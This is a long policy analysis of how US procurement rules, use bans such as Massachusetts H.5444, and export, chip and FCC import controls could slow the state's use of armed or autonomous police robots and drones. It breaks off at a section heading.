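The easiest way around a limit on armed robots is to buy an unarmed one and add the weapon later, as Dallas police did in 2016. California's law addresses this by requiring a department to get fresh approval before existing equipment is used for a new purpose, in a new manner or by a new person, even in an emergency. But enforcing the rule depends on somebody noticing the change, and officers in the middle of a siege may act without approval and justify it afterwards.

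Software updates are harder to oversee. A new program that let a robot choose its own targets would surely count as a new manner of use, but the annual reports list equipment by the manufacturer's model number, so the robot's entry would be the same before and after the update. The law also refers to "remotely piloted" vehicles, and a department could argue that an unarmed robot that pilots itself is not one. A new rule should name autonomous robots and treat a major software update as a new purchase.

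Police can also get around limits on purchases by using outside funding or accepting donated equipment. A council that controls only the police budget has no say over a donated robot, or over surplus military equipment, which the Pentagon can give to police free of charge. California closed this gap by requiring approval before a department applies for a grant, accepts a donation, or borrows or leases equipment. In March 2023, the Los Angeles City Council put off for 60 days a vote on accepting a donated robot dog because of worries about surveillance. The police and the manufacturer had both promised that it would carry no weapons.

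Such pauses tend to be short. Police in Los Angeles and New York each had a robot dog by the time Isaacs and colleagues wrote their survey later that year. New York's police had cancelled a contract for one in 2021 after the public objected.

Finally, a different agency can buy the robots. If a city bars its police from having robots, federal agents can still bring their own without the city council's approval.

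### ICE buys robot dogs

Federal agencies in the US face few barriers to buying robots, as a planned purchase by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shows. On 27 August 2026, ICE posted in a public database of the Department of Homeland Security's expected purchases that it planned to buy Boston Dynamics' Spot robots for between $1 million and $2 million. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) reports that ICE wanted the robots for inspection and for assessing hazards in dangerous places, gave an Army base in Georgia as the place of performance, and did not intend to invite competing bids.

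ICE published a market research notice about four-legged robots in early September. It signed an order for $1,304,296 on 25 September, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). The seller was RADeCO, a distributor that adapts Spot for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. RADeCO made the only offer, and ICE never posted the purchase itself on the government's site for contract opportunities. At Spot's list price of about $75,000, the money would buy at most 17 robots, and probably fewer because the order includes accessories.

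These robots are unarmed and remotely operated, and ICE has said that they will not replace officers. Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that one stated use is searching tunnels at the Mexican border. A dozen or so of these robots do not, in practice, bring the United States closer to a robot police force, but the procedure is worrying because it would have been much the same for a more dangerous machine that ICE could describe as a commercial product.

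NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that Congress's influence came mainly through the budget, and that Congress had given ICE more than three times its annual funding that summer. Individual members can object, but ICE does not have to comply. The same week as the robot plan, 16 senators asked the agency to drop a purchase of gloves that deliver electric shocks. Hours later, ICE published the award of a $16.7 million contract for 6,000 pairs.

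Boston Dynamics forbids customers from arming its robots and requires US police users to publish a policy before using Spot, but it did not answer when reporters asked what happens to a customer who breaks its terms. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* that such terms offer almost no protection during an abuse. He argued that the checks are the agent holding the controller, the network setup the government chose, and lawsuits or public pressure afterwards. Contract terms for the AI itself raise a similar problem.

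A federal version of California's law would make ICE publish a use policy and wait for approval from someone outside the executive branch before buying robots. This would be slow and probably pointless for small purchases. Congress could instead require approval for any armed or autonomous robot, and for other robots once an agency's total purchases exceed a certain number, so that the agency could not avoid review by splitting a large order.

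### What to look for in budgets and contracts

Until such rules exist, journalists and legislators have to find purchases themselves, which they can do using federal records. Schiff (2026) used two public spending databases to show that ICE and Customs and Border Protection had committed more than $144 million to weapons, ammunition and accessories in a year (*ICE and CBP Weapons Spending Report*).

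The first sign of a purchase may be a forecast or a request for information from suppliers. How much warning this gives critics varies a lot. ICE signed its order 29 days after its forecast appeared. The ATF (2024), the federal bureau that deals with firearms and explosives, was openly seeking bids for portable legged robots in November 2024 and awarded the contract about eight months later, in July 2025, according to the contract database HigherGov.

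Searching by category can miss robots. ICE, for example, filed its plan under general purpose machinery. Searching for the names of models, manufacturers and distributors works better. Anyone looking only for contracts with Boston Dynamics would have missed the RADeCO order. Maintenance contracts can also reveal robots that an agency already has. Federal Compass, another contract database, lists a $28,000 maintenance order that a Homeland Security training centre placed with Boston Dynamics in February 2026.

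A few unarmed robots are weak evidence that an agency is preparing to do without human enforcers. These would be stronger:

- orders for weapon mounts, Tasers or sprayers that fit robots the agency already owns;
- software licences that let one operator run many robots, or let robots act without an operator;
- purchases in the hundreds, especially if the agency is also cutting jobs for officers;
- a new permitted use in a written policy, or a missing ban, like the one that activists spotted in New Orleans.

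City council papers can show the same things on a smaller scale, in grant applications, donation offers and, in California, annual equipment reports. Classified military programmes will not appear in these records, so outsiders would have to rely on legislators with access to secret budgets.

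## Banning uses by law

A use ban is a law that forbids certain uses of a robot, whoever owns it. It can cover donated, borrowed and privately owned robots, which a limit on a police department's purchases may miss. Several US states and cities have considered such laws. Some mainly target private citizens who mount guns on robots and others mainly target the police, but the wording of the exceptions often matters more than the stated aim.

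### What Massachusetts would forbid

The most detailed proposal is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, which the state's House of Representatives passed in May 2026. It covers any device that can move, navigate or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands, responds to sensor data or does both. That includes drones, robot dogs and humanoids. Because the bill treats remote-controlled robots and autonomous coercive systems alike, police could not avoid it by disputing how autonomous a robot is, but it would also give them no reason to have a human decide when a robot fires.

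The bill defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure people. Its examples include guns, explosives, chemical irritants and kinetic projectiles, such as rubber bullets. Tasers are not listed, but the general wording covers them because they are designed to incapacitate. The word "designed" is a weakness, because a robot that punches or rams people may have no weapon in the legal sense. A humanoid's arms are designed to lift boxes, and a drone's frame is designed to hold its motors. It is also unclear whether a humanoid that picks up a rifle off the ground is "equipped" with it.

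Anyone who knowingly makes, modifies, sells, transfers, possesses or operates an armed robot would face prison. The sentence would be 18 months to five years for a first offence, five to seven years for a second, and ten to fifteen years for a fourth. Judges could not suspend the sentence, and a first offender would have to serve at least 18 months.

Possession is the most important item on that list. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter a leader who controls the prosecutors and is ready to break the constitution. The law would help prevent a coup, if at all, by keeping armed robots out of police armouries in the years before. A ban on possession also reduces the stockpile effect, although departments could still own guns and unarmed robots and combine them the day after repeal.

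A separate clause would ban anyone, including an official acting with legal authority, from physically restraining a person with a robot or trying to. It would also ban using a robot to threaten a crime or criminally harass someone. A first offence would carry up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a repeat offence up to ten years. The bill's exceptions for police concern armed robots used on explosives and property, so even police could not legally use Wrap Technologies' drone attachment, which fires a restraint at a person.

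This clause fits the refusal argument better than the weapons ban does. Under it, a government that wants to lock up its opponents would need human officers to seize them. But the bill does not define physical restraint. A robot grabbing someone's arm clearly counts, but rows of robots blocking both ends of a street full of protesters might not.

A ban could be hard to enforce against the police, since prosecutors rely on officers for their cases and may be slow to charge them. The bill partly addresses this by letting any individual sue over a violation, for damages or a court order, and recover legal fees if they win. Since merely keeping an armed robot would usually break the law, a resident might be able to sue before it hurt anyone. But the bill does not specify whether a plaintiff could sue the department or only its officers, and a court might still require the resident to show some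 personal harm.

### Who would be exempt

None of this would apply to the US Defense Department or the Massachusetts National Guard, which would matter more in a coup than any city's police. This law would not stop soldiers from using robots to restrain or shoot people.

Exempting the Defense Department makes little difference, because a state has almost no power over the federal armed forces. Exempting the Guard was a choice, because Massachusetts could restrict its own Guard at least while the governor commands it. Governors send the Guard to riots that police cannot contain, so the state could end up banning police from using armed robots against a crowd while allowing the Guard to use them at the same riot.

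The bill exempts defence companies for robots covered by a Defense Department contract or a waiver from the state attorney general. The attorney general can grant other waivers only for education, entertainment and research on preventing people from arming robots, but the waiver for defence companies has no stated purpose, and the bill does not define a defence company. An attorney general could therefore let a supplier build armed robots for almost any customer, although the ban on possession would still apply to a police department that bought them.

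The police exception is much narrower. Officers may possess or operate an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for some related testing and training. A police robot could therefore blow open a gunman's door or shoot out his tyres, but it could not target him. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety read similar wording in a California bill the same way, and concluded that officers could not repeat what police did in Dallas. News reports made the exception sound broad enough to let a robot shoot a gunman. Athol Daily News reported that police could use weaponised robots "for bomb disposal or imminent threats", and Winchester News (2026) gave much the same account.

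Even so, the exception has gaps:

- It depends on what the police intend to destroy, so a department might defend an explosive charge that demolished a wall and killed the man behind it.
- It does not require a human operator to order each use of the weapon.
- It does not limit numbers. A department could keep a hundred armed robots if it could persuade a court that they were all for breaking down doors.

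It also contains a drafting error. The testing and training exception refers to the uses allowed by "clauses (ii) and (iii)", which are property destruction and the exception itself. The drafters presumably meant bomb disposal and property destruction. Under this wording, a bomb squad that practised with an explosive charge on its robot might be committing a crime with an 18-month minimum sentence.

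As written, the warrant requirement applies only to robots that carry a weapon or a bomb disrupter, and only where an officer would need a warrant to enter, so it doesn't cover an unarmed camera drone. Winchester News overstated the requirement, describing it as covering any drone or robot that enters private property.

Police departments would also have to report each quarter on every use of a robot with a weapon or disrupter. The reports would give the time, target, objective and legal reason, and whether the police had a warrant. The state would publish them once a year. The reports would not show how many armed robots a department owns, how many one person was controlling, or whether a human ordered the use of force. Adding those details would take little work and give legislators a much better idea of how close the police were to replacing human enforcers. California's law on military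 equipment already requires departments to report quantities.

### The bill's fate in the Senate

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May, and it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The only member to vote against it, Republican John Gaskey, did not speak in the debate. The Senate had not voted on the bill by 31 July, when formal sessions traditionally end. On 2 September, LegiScan still listed the 21 May referral as the latest action.

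New rules let Massachusetts legislators hold formal sessions after July, but this was little help to H.5444. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that those sessions can take up bills already in conference committees, where six members work out a compromise between the two chambers. H.5444 had not reached a conference committee because the Senate had never passed its own version.

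The bill could still pass in two ways. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a law firm's analysis, suggested that legislators might add it to a large economic development bill. It could also pass in an informal session, though one member's objection is usually enough to block a bill there. Otherwise it will lapse when the two-year session ends around the new year, as its predecessor did. The final entry for that earlier bill, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024), is "No further action taken", dated 31 December 2024.

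### Hobbyists or the state

California's AB 2681 had more legislative support than the Massachusetts bill but also failed to become law. The Assembly passed it 71 to 0, and according to Mintz, both chambers approved it unanimously. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he wanted police to be able to use robots for less-lethal force in some standoffs.

According to the Senate committee's analysis, AB 2681 would have banned making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating an armed robot, with exceptions for police similar to those in Massachusetts. It would not have banned possession, so a department that already had armed robots could have kept them in storage until the law changed. The fine was $1,000 to $5,000, or up to about $20,500 with the state's usual surcharges. That might deter a hobbyist, but a police department could easily afford it.

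The committee knew of no opponents when it considered the bill in June 2024. Boston Dynamics sponsored the bill, and its supporters included a trade association for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The bill's author, Assemblymember Weber, argued that viral videos might encourage people to arm their own robots and that such images hurt robotics companies. Opposition came at the last minute, and Weber felt "blindsided", according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024). The governor's veto message echoed arguments from police groups.

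Manufacturers have good reasons to support these bills, because home-made armed robots damage their reputation and a ban loses them few sales if it exempts military work. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) describes their support as part of a public relations battle against people who post videos of armed robots to millions of viewers. Several of the companies had already pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Wessling's *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (2025) reports that Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for the Massachusetts Senate's companion bill in July 2025.

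Civil liberties groups have supported the same bills. The ACLU of Massachusetts commended the sponsors of the 2023 version and called weaponised robots an unacceptable threat to safety and basic rights. The companies, however, are mostly worried about hobbyists, while the civil liberties groups are also worried about the police. A bill can win nearly every vote while legislators think of it as a ban on home-made armed robots, then face opposition when police notice that it also applies to them. This seems to have happened in California, so the 155 to 1 vote in Massachusetts is weak evidence that legislators there would keep supporting the bill if police objected.

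New York State has a bill from each camp. The Responsible Robotics Act (S3133), which Boston Dynamics supports, would fine people $25,000 to $100,000 for arming robots and forbid civilians to use a robot to restrain anyone. The uses it lists for government officials are again bomb disposal and destroying property during an imminent threat to life. If those are the only exceptions, the bill would restrict police more than suggested by Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, which presents it as a law for civilians that exempts police.

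The other New York bill would ban police from using armed robots or unarmed robots that might injure someone, and from using robots for surveillance, according to LegiList's summary, *S 3049* (2025). The bill was in a Senate committee in January 2026.

On 30 April 2026, New York City Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced the Asimov Act, a bill that would turn an internal police policy against arming robots into city law (Hoodline, 2026). This would prevent the kind of quiet revision that New Orleans police attempted. Gutiérrez told CBS News that robot dogs should not replace police officers, a position closer to the refusal argument than anything the manufacturers have said. But the bill does not cover drones, which police already have in large numbers.

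| Bill | Who it would bind | What it would ban | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Civilians; police, with exceptions | Armed robots and drones; restraint by robot | Passed House, in Senate committee (September 2026) |
| California AB 2681 | Civilians; police, with exceptions | Armed robots and drones | Vetoed (2024) |
| New York S3133 | Civilians; police to an unclear extent | Armed robots and drones; restraint by civilians' robots | Proposed (March 2025) |
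| New York S 3049 | Police | Armed robots, robots that may injure, surveillance robots | In committee (January 2026) |
| New York City's Asimov Act | City police | Armed robots and uses likely to injure, but not drones | Introduced (April 2026) |

A ban that applied only to civilians would do almost nothing to prevent a coup by the government, because the state would be the only legal user of armed robots. It would make it harder for a company or a rich individual to assemble a private robot force, which is also worth preventing. If a ban applied only to police, a city could hire a security company whose robots the law did not cover. The Massachusetts approach, which bans armed robots for everyone with listed exceptions, avoids both problems if the exceptions are narrow.

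Laws that bind the police are politically possible. By 2017, Nevada, North Carolina, Vermont, Wisconsin and Oregon had banned armed drones for everyone, including police, according to The Blaze's *Connecticut bill would allow police to put deadly weapons on drones* (2017). *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, EFF, November 2026) is therefore too sweeping about drones when it says many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from police who deploy armed drones and robots. The five states acted when few police departments had a use for armed drones. Such laws will probably be harder to pass once companies are selling drones with Tasers and departments have begun to rely on them.

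### Lethal force or any force

In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots was not enough. It said a good law would cover both drones and ground robots and forbid using them to cause any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers or a physical blow. It also said cities and states should stop buying armed models.

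None of the bills in the table clearly meets that standard. The Massachusetts bill covers drones and most less-lethal weapons, but it might not cover a robot that hits people with its own body, and police could still keep armed robots for the permitted uses. The Asimov Act covers physical blows better because it forbids any use likely to cause injury, but it leaves out drones. It is stricter than the bill that two council members proposed in New York in 2021, whose ban on uses of unarmed robots applied only when death or serious injury was substantially likely. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the New York bill as a model.

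For someone worried about a coup, EFF is right to include less-lethal force in a ban, because such force is enough to clear protesters from a square. If police could put less-lethal weapons on robots, they would also acquire the mounts, the trained operators and the habit of using force by robot, so replacing a Taser with a gun would be a small step.

The objection to a ban is that a robot with a Taser might save someone an officer would otherwise shoot. Sacramento County Sheriff Jim Cooper made this argument in 2026 against a California bill on another less-lethal device. He told legislators that they could not demand less lethal force while taking away the alternatives, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *AB 2760 Limits Peace Officers' Ability to Use Methods to Save Lives*. North Dakota had accepted that reasoning in 2015, when it became the first state to allow armed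 drones but limited them to weapons such as stun guns, rubber bullets and tear gas.

A federal bill, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, would require the Federal Aviation Administration to create a streamlined approval process for police drones with non-lethal weapons such as Tasers, according to the Office of Senator Jim Justice. Federal aviation rules are now one of the main obstacles to such drones, so a state that relies on those rules instead of passing its own law could lose that barrier if the bill passes.

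A compromise is possible because police mostly describe sieges, while the refusal argument is mostly about crowds and arrests. A law could let one remote-controlled robot use less-lethal force against a barricaded, armed suspect and forbid any robot to use force at a public gathering. This would keep most of the benefit the sheriff has in mind. However, a government can get around the ban by calling a protest a riot, or an occupied university building a siege. Limiting the number of robots at each incident would help, because a single robot cannot do much against a thousand people, whatever the police call them.

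### Weapons or human control

A law could instead regulate who decides to use force. Atlanta's city council was debating the H.A.L.T. Act in October 2026, and its full name, Human Authority over Lethal Technology, suggests this approach. Liliana Bakhtiari, the councilmember who introduced it, said it "doesn't take a lot to weaponize what is already there", according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026), which is a reason not to rely on a weapons ban alone.

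A rule requiring human control has a loophole if a human can approve force without really deciding anything. If software picks the targets and an operator presses "yes" forty times a minute, a department could claim that a person ordered every shot. The Atlanta ordinance would leave another gap if it covered only lethal force, as its title suggests, because a robot could then use tear gas or a Taser without anyone's approval.

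Violations of a ban on autonomous force are also harder to prove than violations of a ban on armed robots. A photograph can show a gun on a robot, but a prosecutor needs the department's own records to show that nobody ordered a shot. The law could shift the burden of proof to the department by treating any use of force by a robot as autonomous unless the department produces a command log showing who ordered it, like the logs the Policing Project proposes. A department that lost or altered its logs would then be presumed to have broken the law.

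The two rules work better together. A legislature could ban armed robots, allow a short list of exceptions such as bomb disposal, and require a named human operator for every use of force under those exceptions. The Massachusetts bill has the ban and the list. Adding the operator requirement would take one sentence and would stop the bill's property exception from allowing robots that fire without a human decision.

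### Permanent or expiring

H.5444 has no end date. A permanent ban like this is simpler to write than a temporary one, but a legislative majority can still repeal it. A leader whose party controls the legislature could get it repealed quickly, without anyone having to show that safeguards were ready. A permanent ban may also be harder to pass, because police and manufacturers would have to give up the banned uses for good.

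California recently passed a temporary ban on a type of police equipment. LegiScan's *CA AB2760* (2026) records that the law, which covers wearable electroshock devices, entered the state's statutes on 29 September. It was an act to "add and repeal" a section of the legal code, the wording California uses for a rule that ends automatically. The law does not concern robots, but it shows that the state could restrict a less-lethal police weapon two years after the veto of AB 2681. The time limit may have made the restriction easier to accept.

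If a ban has an end date, legislators have to choose it years in advance, without knowing when robots or safeguards will be ready. A ban that ends too early gains no time. If it ends once robots can replace human enforcers but before the safeguards are ready, it expires when it is most needed, and manufacturers will have had years to prepare their stock for that date. Opponents of an extension would only need to block a vote, which can happen easily, as it did with the Massachusetts bill despite 155 votes in favour.

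Legislators could instead keep the ban in place until two conditions were met. Independent testers would first have to certify that the robots refuse unlawful orders, that command over them is divided, and that auditors can detect hidden loyalties. The legislature would then have to vote to lift the ban. The testers would be the weak point, because a determined government could replace or pressure them. Letting the courts and the opposition appoint some of the testers would help, as would publishing the test results before the vote.

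## Restricting exports and imports of robots

Trade rules act on the supply of robots, whereas bans on using them and limits on procurement apply to people and agencies within one country. An export restriction limits sales of robots, parts or software to foreign buyers, so it could slow deployment by a foreign government that wants to use robots against its own people. An import ban could slow deployment in the country that adopts it, because its police and army would have fewer robots to buy.

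The United States restricts both exports and imports of robots, but it did not adopt these rules to protect the power of soldiers and police to refuse orders. Its export rules for drones are mostly about missiles and military advantage, and its import rules are about spying, hacking and American manufacturing. Their record still gives some idea of how much time such rules could gain for safeguards.

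### How export licensing treats drones

A US company that wants to sell a civilian drone abroad has to check a list kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If the drone fits a technical description on the list, the company may need a licence, depending on the destination. The State Department regulates exports of military drones under a separate list.

A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January gives the main export-control entry for civilian drones. It covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for 30 to 60 minutes if they can take off and fly steadily in gusts of 25 knots. The entry does not mention cameras, autonomy or the number of drones one person can command. Crop-spraying drones with tanks of more than 20 litres count as missile technology. Neither that category nor the main entry covers a swarm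 of drones that could chase protesters but can fly for only 25 minutes.

The January rule also loosened the controls. US companies could previously send the 30-to-60-minute models without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. They can now send them to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS justified the change partly by pointing out that buyers can easily get such drones elsewhere. It expects the change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

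Large drones come under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement from 1987. Its 35 member states try to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. They are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

The United States relaxed its interpretation of that rule in 2020 for drones slower than 800 km/h. In September 2025, it announced that it would review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter jets. According to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025), this would make it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which are large, remotely piloted military drones.

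An MQ-9 drone could kill a rebel leader, but it could not clear a crowd from a square or guard a prison. The machines that might replace police are much smaller, so limits on payload and range do not cover them. Small drones also have an advantage in war, according to DroneXL (2026), which says a $500 drone can destroy a $5 million tank. It attributes this advantage to production volume, software updates and how quickly factories adapt.

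US officials consider human rights in export licensing mainly for goods in a category called crime control, which includes handcuffs and riot shields. They generally approve these exports unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the goods to abuse human rights. Supporters of delay would want a similar test for robots, but the control list entry for civilian drones does not include crime control as a reason for requiring a licence. Officials can also consider human rights when they review applications to export other goods, but only if the export requires a licence.

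BIS could add crime control to the drone entry as a reason for restricting exports, and write a matching entry for ground robots. The entries would need to cover weapon mounts, restraint devices and software that lets one person command many machines. Officials could then approve a robot for a foreign fire service and refuse it to the riot police, though they would have trouble checking who used it later.

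### When refusing a sale gains time

A government that cannot buy from one country can buy from another or build its own robots. If the technology is ready, the time gained is roughly the shortest of three periods:

G = min(A, B, R)

An export restriction delays a buyer until the restriction ends, the buyer gets robots from another seller, or the buyer builds its own, whichever comes first. A ten-year restriction would gain only six months if the buyer needed five years to build its own robots but could get them from another seller in six months.

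For most robots, A is short because of China. Chinese companies have about 95% of the humanoid market, according to the Koetsier article, and Quartz (2026) reports that China also dominates the market for four-legged robots. DJI, a Chinese company, had 70% of the world drone market in 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the MTCR. If Washington blocked an interior ministry from buying Boston Dynamics' robot dogs, the ministry could probably buy Chinese ones within months.

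In December 2020, the United States restricted the drone maker DJI's access to American technology, partly on human-rights grounds. According to ABC News, one reason was that DJI supplied drones to Chinese police who were watching members of the Uyghur minority. DJI still dominated the world market four years later. It might have grown faster without the restriction, but it evidently managed to obtain or replace the parts it needed.

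Restricting parts can work better than restricting finished robots if few companies make the parts. The precision reducers in a humanoid's joints are one candidate because they are already scarce, but Chinese companies make them too. A buyer may also have a substitute under development. In 2020, Canada stopped exporting the camera turrets that Turkey used on its armed drones, and within weeks a Turkish company was flight-testing its own turret.

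Agreement among allies would make A longer by closing off other sellers, but such agreement can be fragile. Each member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), for example, interprets the rules for itself. The US changed its drone export policy in 2020 against explicit requests from close allies, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.

Competition makes exporting countries reluctant to restrict sales. A US official told Reuters that the 2025 change would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that the same concern has motivated US proposals since 2017. It also reports the counterargument that the existing standards are widely seen as effective.

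Some analysts think that selling more of these weapons would make the world safer. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that spreading advanced US drones and missiles to selected countries is part of the solution. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* also welcomes the looser reading of the MTCR, but calls for updated standards and strong safeguards alongside it.

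For police robots, the best version of this argument is that a careful seller can attach conditions. It could require command logs, or stop providing updates and spare parts after an abuse. A government that buys elsewhere may face no conditions. However, a seller competing with unconditional offers will be tempted to drop its conditions or ignore violations.

### Buyers that become makers

A refused buyer may also build its own industry and then sell to others. Turkey, the usual example, became a major exporter of armed drones after US lawmakers resisted selling them to it in the early 2010s. Turkish engineers had already begun working on drones by then, so the refusals probably sped up the industry rather than created it.

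An export restriction can gain a few years in one country but lose time in others if the refused buyer develops its own robots and exports them. Suppose a refused buyer needs five years to develop riot-control robots, then sells them to ten governments that no existing company would have supplied. This risk is greatest with large, technically capable countries. A small dictatorship is unlikely to build its own humanoids, but it can still buy them from China.

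Restrictions on robots that nobody makes yet are less likely to backfire. No country is known to export a system that can police a city without human officers. If the few countries able to develop one agreed early to require licenses for its sale, they would not have to take customers away from their own companies. The agreement would have to include China, but talks on autonomous weapons give little reason to expect China to join soon.

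### The chip rule of November 2026

Advanced chips suit export restrictions better than robots do, because few companies can design or manufacture such chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the computing used for AI, including AI that could run robots. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

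According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

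The new control on data centres could delay Chinese developers in building AI that runs robots well enough, but it would not delay factories in making enough robots. If software is holding robots back, as Ajeya Cotra suspects, slowing AI development could matter more than limiting hardware. However, a trained program can run on a chip inside the robot, which the control does not cover. A developer might also train a robot controller with less computing power than the threshold.

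The same rule formally abolished a licence category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had announced the category in January 2025 but then declined to enforce it. Weights matter for robots because they are easy to copy.

Chip policy has also changed direction within a year. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began judging them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Companies that expect such changes can stock up while the rules are loose.

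### The US ban on new foreign robots

The US restricts robot imports mainly through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and the FCC cannot authorise new equipment on its "Covered List". It added foreign-made drones to that list in December 2025 and foreign-made mobile robots on 28 July 2026. The restriction applies to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that most people take China to be the target.

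The robot listing is broad. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), it covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and use software to navigate, collect data or take remote commands. That includes humanoids and robot dogs, but also many robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Fixed factory arms are exempt.

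According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the listing also does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of robots. A president commands federal agents and soldiers but not city police, so restricting federal agencies would do more to prevent a coup. Other laws restrict federal purchases of Chinese drones, but federal agencies can buy American robots freely, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement did with its robot dogs.

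Companies have several other ways to keep selling:

- They can continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised before the listing.
- They can ask the Department of War for approval of a new model or a whole class of robots.
- They can build in the United States, if American parts make up more than 65% of a robot's value. The threshold rises to 70% in 2029.

K&L Gates adds that the FCC allows some software updates to robots already authorised but requires a separate waiver for hardware changes. The robots' software can therefore improve while their hardware stays much the same. A rule meant to delay autonomous coercive systems would instead apply the strictest review to updates that change how a robot uses force.

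The stated reasons for the listing resemble RAND's worry about a flaw shared by many robots. One vulnerability discovered in early 2026 gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including their cameras and microphones. Another, from September 2025, let an attacker take over a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree and look for others nearby. Keeping out foreign robots may reduce the risk that a foreign state hijacks them, but it does not reduce the risk that a president misuses American ones.

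### What happened to police drones

US police and fire departments rely heavily on Chinese drones. Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* cites an estimate of roughly 25,000 DJI drones in public safety agencies. Agencies can keep flying these drones and buy more of the same models, so the federal listing will reduce the supply only gradually. Diaz (2026) reports in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* that the restrictions raise costs for police forces short of money.

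Florida gives a better idea of what a stricter rule does. Since 2023, it has let police use only drones from approved manufacturers, so departments had to stop using most of the drones they owned. The figures below come from the Miami Herald and, for Lee County, from the public broadcaster WGCU (2023).

| Agency | Drones grounded or made obsolete | Drones owned before |
|---|---|---|
| Orange County Sheriff | 19 | 25 |
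| Hillsborough County Sheriff | 15 | 16 |
| Collier County Sheriff | 31 | 31 |
| Tampa Police | 7 | 7 |
| Lee County Sheriff | 38 | 41 |

Replacements were expensive. The Lee County sheriff estimated $15,000 for each small drone and $50,000 to $65,000 for each medium-range one, so replacing all 38 would have cost at least $570,000. Some users also found the approved models less reliable. According to Police Magazine, one user told legislators that the approved drones had failed five times in a year and a half, while DJI drones had not failed.

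How long the shortage lasted depended on the department's budget. DroneXL (2025) reports that the Broward County sheriff grounded 63 DJI drones worth $300,000 and replaced them with only three, while Orange County replaced 16 DJI drones with 18 from Skydio. The state offered up to $25,000 per replacement, the price the small city of Port Richey paid for each of its new Skydio drones.

Florida's rule quickly cut the number of police drones, which few other measures have done. But it worked by raising prices and grounding existing drones, so a wealthy department could recover by spending more, and a national government could do so even more easily.

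### Disguised imports

Companies easily evaded the drone listing. Techdirt's *Trump FCC Hilariously Bungles Chinese ‘Drone Ban’* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, draws on an investigation by The Verge into new companies that sell barely disguised DJI drones. One company declared that it made its drones at a Pasadena address, which is a coworking space that forbids manufacturing, and named a Texas electronics recycler as its assembler.

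Konrad Iturbe, a software developer, had spotted many of these companies because their products used the same communication protocols as DJI's. The FCC wrote to ten companies about suspected evasion and got no answer. It then proposed fining each company $25,000 for not responding, according to sUAS News' *‘Shell game’ exposed* (2026). A company with steady drone sales could treat that amount as a business cost. A week later, Moon's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (2026) reported that the FCC planned to ban companies suspected of reselling DJI products.

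Evasion on this scale would undermine attempts to keep armed robots from private buyers. It matters less for police, because a department has to store and maintain its robots and usually account for them in a budget. Inspectors could compare a department's robots with known hardware and software, much as Iturbe did, instead of relying on the address a seller puts on a form.

### When an import ban builds an industry

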